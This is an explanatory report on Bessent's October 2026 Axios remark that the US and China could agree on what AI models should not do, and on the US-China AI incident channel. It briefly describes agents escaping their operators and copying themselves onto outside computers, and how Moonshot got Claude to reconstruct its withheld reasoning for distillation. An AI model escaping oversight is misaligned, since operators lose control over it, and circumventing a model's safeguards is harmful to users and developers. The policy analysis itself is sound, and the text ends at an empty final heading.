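# The October 2026 Axios report that the US and China could agree on prohibited uses of AI models

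## What was reported in October 2026, and what came before it?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview published by the American news outlet Axios on 3 October 2026 that he thought the United States and China could agree on what artificial intelligence (AI) models should not do. Nobody reported an agreement, a draft text or a list of banned uses. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), the Axios article about the interview, led with another of Bessent's ideas, that the two countries should alert each other when something goes wrong with AI. Russian-language outlets, including Vesti.az in *Бессент* (2026), led with the remark about limits. Vesti.az got it from the Russian state news agency TASS.

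### The people, and why a treasury secretary is among them

Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, is US Treasury secretary under President Donald Trump. His counterpart in these talks, and in trade negotiations, is He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, make the decisions. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

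The US Treasury does not normally have much to do with AI. Bessent is leading the AI talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already put him in charge of, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The same analysis predicts problems with this arrangement because Bessent has a small staff and many security, science and commerce agencies will want to take part.

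Warnings from financial institutions gave Bessent a further reason to get involved. Early in 2026 they warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money (Mueller, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, 2026). One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of that if Fedwire failed. In April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

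Bessent then helped move the administration away from its hands-off approach to AI. He helped shape a June 2026 executive order that set up a government review of advanced models before release. According to Asia Society, national security agencies under the order use a classified test of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages but does not require developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It also put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. Bessent has called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

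### Models, weights and the dangers both governments name

An AI model is a trained system, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model Kimi, that produces text, computer code or actions. One model can serve many purposes, and can use the same skill to repair a bank's software or to look for ways to break into it.

Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Most leading American companies keep their models' weights secret and let customers use the models only through the companies' own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Bessent, like many people, calls such models "open source".

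The difference between closed and open-weight models matters for any talk of limits, because a company can withdraw a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public until the government relented, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A similar order could not remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Users can also strip out the safeguards without the developer knowing, and MacCarthy and Schonander regard the security of such models as an unsolved technical problem.

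Almost all Chinese models are open, but the Trump administration also favors open models, so this is not quite an American complaint about China. The administration's July 2025 AI plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and in September 2026 Bessent said the United States needed more of them to counter China's, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

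A non-state actor is a criminal gang, a terrorist group or any other party that is not a government. American officials feared that such groups would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). ("Guardrails" is the usual loose word for safeguards of any kind, from a filter inside a model to a rule between states.)

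Chinese scholars describe much the same dangers in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) worry that AI lowers the skill needed for a serious cyberattack, and that small groups or even individuals could acquire biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

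Another fear concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or working on other computers. An agent that escapes its operators' control could do damage that nobody ordered. Xiao and colleagues stress that if the damage hits a rival power, its government may mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Scholars do not speak for Beijing, but there is evidence that others in China share these worries. Asia Society notes that the country's official AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results resembled his company's.

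Both governments also want some of these capabilities for themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and by May 2026 the US National Security Agency was testing Mythos, as Axios reported in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. This partly explains why official statements focus on non-state actors, since both governments can promise to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists without giving up their own tools.

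### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments had held talks about AI once before. In November 2023 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed that their officials should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions, which include the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus noted in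 *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

There was no second round of talks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the channel then lapsed when the US administration changed. Trump and Xi talked about cooperating on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, but formal talks on its risks did not resume.

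American commentators usually blame the Chinese delegation. Singer's account is that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy people who wanted the export controls lifted. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios that Beijing had used the meetings mainly to gather information about the United States.

The official record only partly supports this. A Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese side, but both readouts also list the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration, which are not diplomatic bodies. The lists don't show how much the delegates knew about AI. Asia Society argues that generalists staffed the channel on both sides and had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to carry anything through. If so, a better Chinese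 delegation would not have been enough.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before the trip, American officials said they wanted only to see whether the two countries should set up a channel of communication on AI.

Bessent went further on 14 May, telling CNBC "We're going to set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) opened with the claim that the two countries had "unveiled" a protocol, but it quoted Bessent only in the future tense. He did not describe the protocol's contents in the interview. He said that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangement and then take it to the rest of the world.

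Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked what kind, he said, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He answered "Could be" when a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

The White House then left AI out of its written summary of the Trump-Xi summit. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. AI is also not among the main points in *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, a comparison of the two governments' accounts by The Asia Group, a consultancy.

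The Chinese statement came on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo did not mention a protocol, non-state actors or guardrails.

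Both sides confirmed only that they would talk. Bessent is the only source for the protocol. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) that the countries had agreed "to establish shared guardrails", which is more than either government said in public. Something similar happened in October, when the headline made a hope for an agreement sound firmer than it was.

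The two countries could also disagree over who would set the rules. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote on the day of Bessent's interview that Beijing would refuse to be "folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-vetting schemes that the United States alone had defined. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects her comment with others from Chinese experts, most of whom favoured talks on a narrow set of shared risks.

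Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed" and discussed who should attend it.

### Dates, May to December 2026

- 13 May: Bessent and He Lifeng met in South Korea to prepare the summit.
- 14–15 May: Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and Bessent spoke of a coming protocol on AI.
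- 19 May: China's Foreign Ministry announced an agreement to open a government dialogue on AI.
- June: Trump's executive order created the voluntary review of advanced models.
- 6–7 July: all 193 UN member states took part in a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
- 16 September: Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026).
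- 20 September: after talks with He in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026).
- 24 September: Trump received Xi at the White House, and later announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Мамров (2026), in *Axios*, an article on the Russian site Vesti.ru.
- 3 October: Axios published its interview with Bessent.
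- Second week of November: Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in New York, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).
- November: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the host city of that year's Asia-Pacific summit.
- December: the United States was due to host the G20 summit near Miami, which Trump had said in May that Xi wanted to attend.

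## What did Bessent say to Axios, and how did it become a report on prohibited uses?

Mike Allen of Axios interviewed Bessent in the Treasury building for "The Axios Show", a video series. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) dates the interview to Friday, 2 October. At 11:35 UTC the next day, Axios (2026) posted an extended video of the interview, and about an hour and a half later it published Brown's article. The article does not mention prohibited uses or things that models should not do. Russian news agencies reported Bessent's remark about these.

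### What Axios printed

Brown began with the notification process. Bessent said he planned to propose it and thought Beijing would agree, although according to Sedensky, Bessent had already made such a proposal to He Lifeng in September.

Bessent told Axios that the September talks had covered two dangers: AI agents that nobody controls, and non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological threats. He had not mentioned uncontrolled agents on CNBC in May, when he proposed keeping models away from criminals. That proposal would not address an agent that escapes the control of a respectable company.

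Bessent also explained why he thought China would cooperate: "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." He said many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, "without guardrails", and can be imported anywhere in the world.

He did not explain what the percentages measured, and they are best read as a figure of speech. A model can match its rivals on one kind of task and be well behind on another. SiliconANGLE reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models on some metrics when it came out.

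Brown added that the Communist Party fears AI could weaken its control over information, a worry that Bessent had not raised. In September, China's spy chief warned that opponents could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. So the two governments can agree that AI is dangerous while having different dangers in mind. A Chinese list of prohibited uses might well include political speech that an American government could not agree to ban.

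The rest of the article is about American companies. Bessent said the administration wanted "safe acceleration". He said that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, but that it reserves the right to step in if a laboratory goes ahead despite safety concerns. He also wanted more attention to "resilience and defense", meaning the protection of critical systems, and less of a single-minded race to build the most powerful model.

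Bessent put the responsibility for safety on the AI labs. Pringle (2026) reported for Fortune, in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, that he had already refused in September to let the government become a "liability shield" for them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had both called for slower development of the most advanced models. When Allen asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

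After the part Brown quotes, Bessent compared the executives to Hannibal Lecter, the fictional serial killer, asking others to stop him before he kills again. A second Vesti.ru article has the fuller passage in Russian. There Bessent also says that the American system looks healthy enough that an AI catastrophe would surprise him, and that alarmism without solutions is not leadership.

Bessent was also unwilling to slow US AI development. International Business Times quoted him as saying that the United States could not lose its lead to the Chinese, because it would then lose its leverage in negotiations with them.

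### The Kimi incident

Bessent's main evidence that China had changed its mind was an incident with Kimi. In Brown's summary, the model "sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic", and Bessent said this had made the Chinese realize how powerful the technology was. Anthropic described something other than an AI system acting on its own, though a reader could easily take the summary that way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude without telling anyone and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

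Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. This practice is known as distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one by training on its answers. The most useful material for this is the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic withholds. Claude returns only a reference to its reasoning, but Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026.

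Customers' secrets were passed on with their requests, including those of two users who believed they were using Kimi. One, whom Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. The other, an engineer at a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese firms.

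Anthropic found that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did much the same with selected customers. The requests it relayed included police surveillance work in China and login credentials for a Russian government database. The credentials came from someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

So a company decided to do this, and no model ran out of control. It happened on Moonshot's own service. Anyone running downloaded Kimi weights on a private computer would have sent nothing to Moonshot, and so nothing to Anthropic. The incident is therefore a poor example of the danger of open-weight models. It is an even poorer example of Kimi's power, because the customers in question were getting their answers from Claude.

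Bessent seems to be right that the affair alarmed Beijing. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. But a regulator can investigate a leak of military and corporate data to a foreign company without having any view on how powerful Chinese models are. Bessent's account of what the Chinese learned from the incident is his own interpretation, and it suits the American case for talks.

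Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with Moonshot and says it is Moonshot's victim. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) treated the story as an allegation. The Chinese investigation makes the allegation more believable but does not confirm the numbers.

Another part of Anthropic's findings fits Bessent's argument better. When another company distils a model from Claude, many of Claude's abilities carry over but its safeguards do not. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either subject. Distillation can therefore produce roughly what Bessent described, a model nearly as able as the original but without its guardrails. Days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he had already said that the United States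 could impose sanctions over foreign models that steal from American companies, SiliconANGLE reported.

### The missing remark

The Russian headlines are based on a TASS report, relayed by Vesti.az, that quotes Bessent as saying, "I think we can agree on what exactly the models should not do." This is a translation back into English from Russian, so his words were probably a little different.

RIA Novosti, another Russian state news agency, published the same remark with more context. In its version, Bessent first says that something will probably not happen, then continues, "But I think we will be able to agree" on what the models should not do. Sputnik China published the answer in Chinese with the same structure, but it belongs to the same state media group as RIA Novosti, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

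In all these versions, Bessent talks about models and what they do, not about areas, sectors or uses. So whatever the original English was, the change from "what models should not do" to "where AI should not be used" is unlikely to be a mistake in translating the quotation.

The agencies disagree about what Allen asked. TASS reported that Bessent said "probably not" when asked whether it made sense for the two countries to exchange information about the capabilities of the models they were developing. RIA Novosti and Sputnik China reported that the question was about Chinese access to American AI technology.

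Refusing to share information about capabilities is very different from refusing access to technology. Information about capabilities could be test results, for instance a warning that a new model can break into bank systems. Access to technology would mean letting China use the model itself, or the means of making it. A government could easily share the information and still refuse access. Perhaps Allen asked about "sharing capabilities", which an interpreter could take either way, but that is a guess.

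If RIA Novosti has the order right, Bessent was turning down one form of cooperation and offering a more modest one instead. He did not bring up limits as his own plan, and none of the agencies reports him giving an example of one. In the TASS story as Vesti.az ran it, the remark on limits comes first, the notification process second and the "probably not" last. A reader could not have known that the first and last were parts of one reply.

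### From "models" to "areas of use"

Mamrov's article on Vesti.ru, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster, came out two hours after Brown's. Its headline includes the phrase "prohibited areas of use" and names Axios as the source. Axios had only a cabinet member's opinion, given in a video, and its own reporter had left that opinion out of her article. A Russian reader, however, would normally take the headline to mean that Axios had learned of a possible agreement.

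Мамров probably worked from TASS, because both texts use the same rather bureaucratic word for whether an exchange of information would be "expedient", and Brown's article has nothing like it. Further down, Мамров wrote that the two sides could agree on specific limits for AI models. This is much closer to the quotation, although Bessent had not specified any limits.

The TASS story on Vesti.az has the same mismatch. Its headline and first sentence are about the areas in which people should not use AI, but the quotation in the next sentence is about models.

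RIA Novosti and Sputnik China based their headlines on the first half of Bessent's answer and reported that Washington was shutting China out. TASS had reported almost the opposite, that the two countries were close to agreeing on something.

| Time on 3 October (UTC) | Outlet | Headline, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 13:11 | Axios, by Brown | U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China |
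| 14:32 | International Business Times | Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns |
| 15:12 | Vesti.ru, by Мамров | Axios: US and China may agree on prohibited areas of use for AI models |
| 17:20 | Sputnik China | US Treasury secretary: US does not plan to open its AI technology to China |
| 17:47 | RIA Novosti | Bessent says US will not give China access to its AI technologies |
| 19:17 | Vesti.az, from TASS | Bessent: US and China can agree in which areas AI should not be used |

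Bessent had said only that something was unlikely, but the retellings dropped his "probably". Mamrov wrote that Bessent had "ruled out" the usefulness of exchanging data on capabilities, and RIA Novosti used the same verb about access to American technology. Sputnik China's headline, with "does not plan to", is a little softer, but its opening sentence is a flat refusal. A short summary by RIA Novosti's own AI, on the same page as the agency's report, includes the refusal and the notification process but omits the remark on limits.

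The omission of "probably" matters most if TASS reported the question correctly. An official who thinks exchanging information probably makes no sense today may think otherwise after a serious incident. "Ruled out" excludes that possibility, and it also excludes the notification process Bessent wanted, which would involve telling China something about what a model had done.

Other outlets took their headlines from what Bessent had said about the AI companies. Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026), in The Next Web, led with Bessent's complaint about alarmism. So did the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) in *贝森特驳斥“AI末日论* (2026), a story about his rejection of AI doom. *El secretario del Tesoro de EE.UU. compara a los gigantes* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, led with his comparison of the companies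 to Hannibal Lecter. Vesti.ru published a story on the Lecter comparison three hours after its story on prohibited uses, and Vesti.az published one from TASS the next day.

No outlet invented the remark. Bessent covered several topics in a long interview, and each newsroom picked the part it thought its readers would care about. But anyone who saw only the Vesti.ru headline would have expected the remark to be the main point of an Axios report, and would not have found it in Brown's article.

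### Whom would a limit bind?

Taken literally, Bessent's sentence was about limits on model behaviour, which a developer has to build into a model so that it won't do certain things, whoever asks. The Russian headlines were instead about prohibited uses, the purposes for which people or states agree not to use AI, whichever model they have.

The rule "no AI in nuclear launch decisions" binds armed forces. Anthropic and Moonshot would not have to change their models to comply with it, and a general could break it by using a harmless model to help decide on a launch. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons falls into the same category.

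A rule that no model may help make a pathogen would bind developers and require nothing of the army. Each company would have to train its models to refuse, or put a filter around them, and then test whether the refusals hold. A government could break such an agreement without using AI itself, by letting a company in its territory release a model without that limit.

The risks Bessent named are a reason to take his words literally. Terrorists and criminals will not respect an agreement between Washington and Beijing about how AI may be used, but a limit inside the model would at least hinder them. It would also hinder an agent that has escaped its operators, which rules on use would not reach because nobody is choosing how the agent is used.

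Bessent was speaking in an interview, though, and may not have chosen his nouns carefully. "Models should not decide to launch nuclear weapons" is a natural sentence, and it describes a prohibited use. The headline writers may have thought they were only putting his remark into plainer language. Their reading is possible, but Bessent mentioned only models, and the headline would lead readers to expect promises from armies and ministries.

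The two kinds of rule can be hard to separate in practice. Anthropic already has a limit of the second kind, a filter that blocks information that would help a novice make a known biological weapon. One customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The research aimed to find the genes the virus uses to shut down a host's defences, and to show that removing one of them weakens the virus in mice. Knowing those genes would be just as useful to someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

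Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect an expert user's intent. It wants to keep filters for the most dangerous material and to give other advanced help with biology only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. But if its decision depends on who is asking and why, the company must again judge uses. A rule against helping to make a pathogen would have to specify which requests a model must refuse to everyone and which it may grant to a trusted laboratory.

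Limits on behaviour would also work worst for open-weight models, where Bessent saw the greatest danger, because users can remove the limits. They would be awkward for him at home too, because the US government would need a way to make American companies comply before it could promise China that their models will not do certain things. In the same interview, Bessent described the government's reviews as voluntary and left safety to the laboratories. Vesti.az, again relaying TASS, took him to mean that the administration did not want tighter control. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would be easier for him in this respect, because the government could order its own armed forces to obey it without needing the companies' cooperation.

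## How does the report relate to the incident notification mechanism?

When Bessent spoke to Axios, neither government had publicly proposed a list of things that AI models should not do. The notification process was much further along. Bessent had proposed it to the Chinese side in September, and the two presidents had agreed to at least part of it a week before the interview. Even so, Axios wrote that Bessent "plans to propose" it.

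### From a proposal to a channel

In a statement to Axios on 16 September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", and that he expected them to cover both open and closed models. He did not mention alerts. Curi and Caputo thought a major breakthrough on safety unlikely. That same week, China's Foreign Ministry had warned against "fear-mongering" and rejected American companies' calls to slow down.

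Four days later Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky reported that Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and compared AI to other cross-border activities where more openness helps.

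The proposal was modest. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese delegation had used the 2024 AI talks in Geneva to protest against American restrictions. Excluding the controls removed the most likely cause of a deadlock, but it also meant that Washington was offering China nothing except the alerts.

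The Chinese government was noncommittal at first. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI-related issues without specifying them. George Chen of The Asia Group was already calling the mechanism the "initial outcome" of the talks, but as of 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted the mechanism.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published its fact sheet on the visit. According to the fact sheet, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general.

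China's State Council confirmed the mechanism on 26 September in almost the same words as the American text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", Trump's term, although the White House had said that both sides would use "SI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported a channel for "AI-related incidents". Bessent's plan therefore had a matching Chinese text, unlike the "protocol" he announced in May.

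But the text is only one sentence long. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" their dialogue on AI but only "agreed to establish" the channel, so the channel probably wasn't working yet when Xi flew home. The agreement was also looser than Bessent's proposal, because a notification mechanism suggests that each side will report certain events, while a communication channel may not require either side to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough, or what the two sides would tell each other.

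On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* lists communication about serious incidents as part of the wider dialogue, which involves no commitment to slow AI down.

### Why Axios wrote "plans to propose"

Axios had already reported the agreement on a channel in Berkowitz's article of 26 September. A week later, Brown mentioned the proposal from the September talks but not the agreement that followed, and described the notification process as a plan.

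Bessent gave Axios the interview on 2 October, a week after the fact sheet, as Brown confirmed in *Trump's economic tightrope messaging of strong economy, high prices* (2026). The explanation therefore can't be that Axios recorded the interview before the summit.

The presidents had agreed on a channel, but somebody still had to propose what to report through it, and perhaps Bessent was talking about that. The wording of the fact sheet fits this reading. So does the Russian article by Мамров, who wrote that the two sides could set up mutual notification and then noted that Trump had already announced a channel for incidents. He evidently saw no contradiction.

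Or Brown may have made a vague remark sound more definite. In the TASS version, carried by Vesti.az, Bessent merely favoured "some kind of notification process" and was confident that Beijing would accept one. Neither TASS nor Brown quotes him as saying that he would propose it. If he said only that there should be a notification process, he could have been announcing a plan or describing one that was already half finished.

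The unfinished channel seems the likelier explanation, since Bessent had negotiated it himself and is unlikely to have forgotten it within a week. But neither article reports him saying that only details remained, and "some kind of" doesn't suggest that he had a detailed draft. The Axios headline certainly made the mechanism look newer than it was. A reader who read it alongside the Russian headlines would have thought that the alert system was an idea for the future and the limits were nearly settled, when the reverse was closer to the truth.

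### What the presidents left open

Governments that set up an alert system have to decide what counts as an incident, who sends the alert, what it contains, how fast it must go out and whether the other side has to answer. Governments have dealt with these questions before, for nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war on 30 September 1971. Each feared that the other might mistake an accident for an attack. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion for more than two days, by which time radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish plant. The United States and China are both parties to the convention, so each already has a duty to warn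 other countries about one kind of accident.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war | An accident at certain kinds of facility that releases radioactive material, or probably will, and could endanger people in another state |
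| Who sends the alert | Either government, mainly over the existing hotline | The state responsible for the facility, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| What it contains | Not specified | Time, place, cause, likely course, details of the release, weather and protective measures |
| How fast | "Immediately" | "Forthwith", with later updates |
| Must anyone answer? | No, but either side may ask for information | The state that had the accident must answer questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can |

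The published text defines what the US–China channel covers only as "SI incidents". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet does not say what would count as one. Bessent's September proposal set the threshold at threats to national security, and he told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and non-state actors. Both nuclear texts start from a physical event, such as a release of radioactive material. Whether something threatens national security is more a matter of opinion, and the official who has to decide may prefer not to notify the other country.

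The Kimi affair is a good test of the notification mechanism. Sensitive Chinese data, including some from a user with probable military links, ended up with an American company. Beijing would surely have considered that a national security matter. But Anthropic discovered it, so Washington would have had to tell Beijing that Chinese secrets were on American servers. It is also debatable whether this was an AI incident, since Moonshot forwarded the requests on purpose.

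Neither September text names an office that would send or receive alerts. Whichever office is chosen will usually learn of an incident second-hand, because a model's developer is likely to notice trouble before any government does. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side also meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That might be faster than going through two governments, although a company has reasons to keep an embarrassing accident quiet. For open-weight models, it is also unclear who would have to report an accident. The 1986 convention gives that duty to the state responsible for the reactor, but if a gang in a third country is running a downloaded model made by China's Moonshot, China may have no control over the gang and Moonshot may never have heard of it.

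The two governments have published nothing about what an alert would contain. This may be the hardest point to agree on, because the most useful alerts would also reveal the most. If an escaped agent is breaking into servers through a flaw that nobody else knows about, the country under attack needs to know what the flaw is to fix it. That country could then use it against others who have not fixed it. According to TASS, Bessent thought the two countries should probably not exchange information about their models' capabilities, and an alert describing the flaw would reveal some of that information.

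Under the 1986 convention, a country describes what escaped from the reactor but doesn't have to hand over the reactor's design. An AI alert could avoid part of the problem in the same way, by giving the time, the addresses the agent is using, the kinds of systems it attacks and any known way to stop it, without revealing how the laboratory built the agent.

No deadline for notification is public either. An AI agent can copy itself to another continent far faster than a radioactive cloud can drift from Ukraine to Sweden, so even a delay of a few hours could matter. But a laboratory knows very little in the early hours. The convention again has a sensible arrangement, which is to send a short notice at once and updates as the facts come in.

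The September texts also do not oblige either side to answer, and China has refused a US request to talk before. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing called it a civilian airship that had blown off course, and Washington called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, even though the two defence ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. China's defence ministry later blamed the Americans for not creating a proper atmosphere for talks.

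If Beijing was telling the truth, the Chinese balloon entered another country unintentionally, as an escaped AI agent might, and an early warning might have spared both sides a crisis. The equipment to give one existed. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis in the title of their commentary. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI alert might well need to use those channels too if the agent had got into military networks.

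### Alerts and limits

An alert system is used after something has gone wrong, while a prohibition is meant to prevent it. Governments can have one without the other. The 1986 convention does not ban any type of reactor, and the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons does not require either country to report anything. The two ideas in Bessent's interview are therefore separate, and neither Axios nor TASS reported that he linked them.

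The alert system is also easier to agree on. The two governments can open a line between them without changing any models, whereas companies in both countries would have to build limits on behaviour into theirs. The line also fits American politics better. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A shared list of forbidden behaviour is closer to what Kratsios opposes than an alert line is.

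Agreed limits would nevertheless make the alerts work better, because they would help to define an incident. If both countries had agreed that no model may copy itself onto outside computers without permission, any such copying would be reportable, and officials would not have to argue about whether it threatened national security. But a model might bring down a payment system while carrying out a permitted task, without breaking any agreed limit, so the two countries would still need a general threshold for damage.

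Limits could also make governments more reluctant to send alerts, because reporting an accident might then mean admitting a broken promise. The 1971 agreement largely avoids this problem by having each side maintain its safeguards against accidental use "as it deems necessary", so an accident is not automatically a violation. An AI agreement could similarly have each country promise that its developers will build in a limit and test it. If the limit failed despite proper tests, the government could report the failure without admitting a breach.

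### An escaped agent

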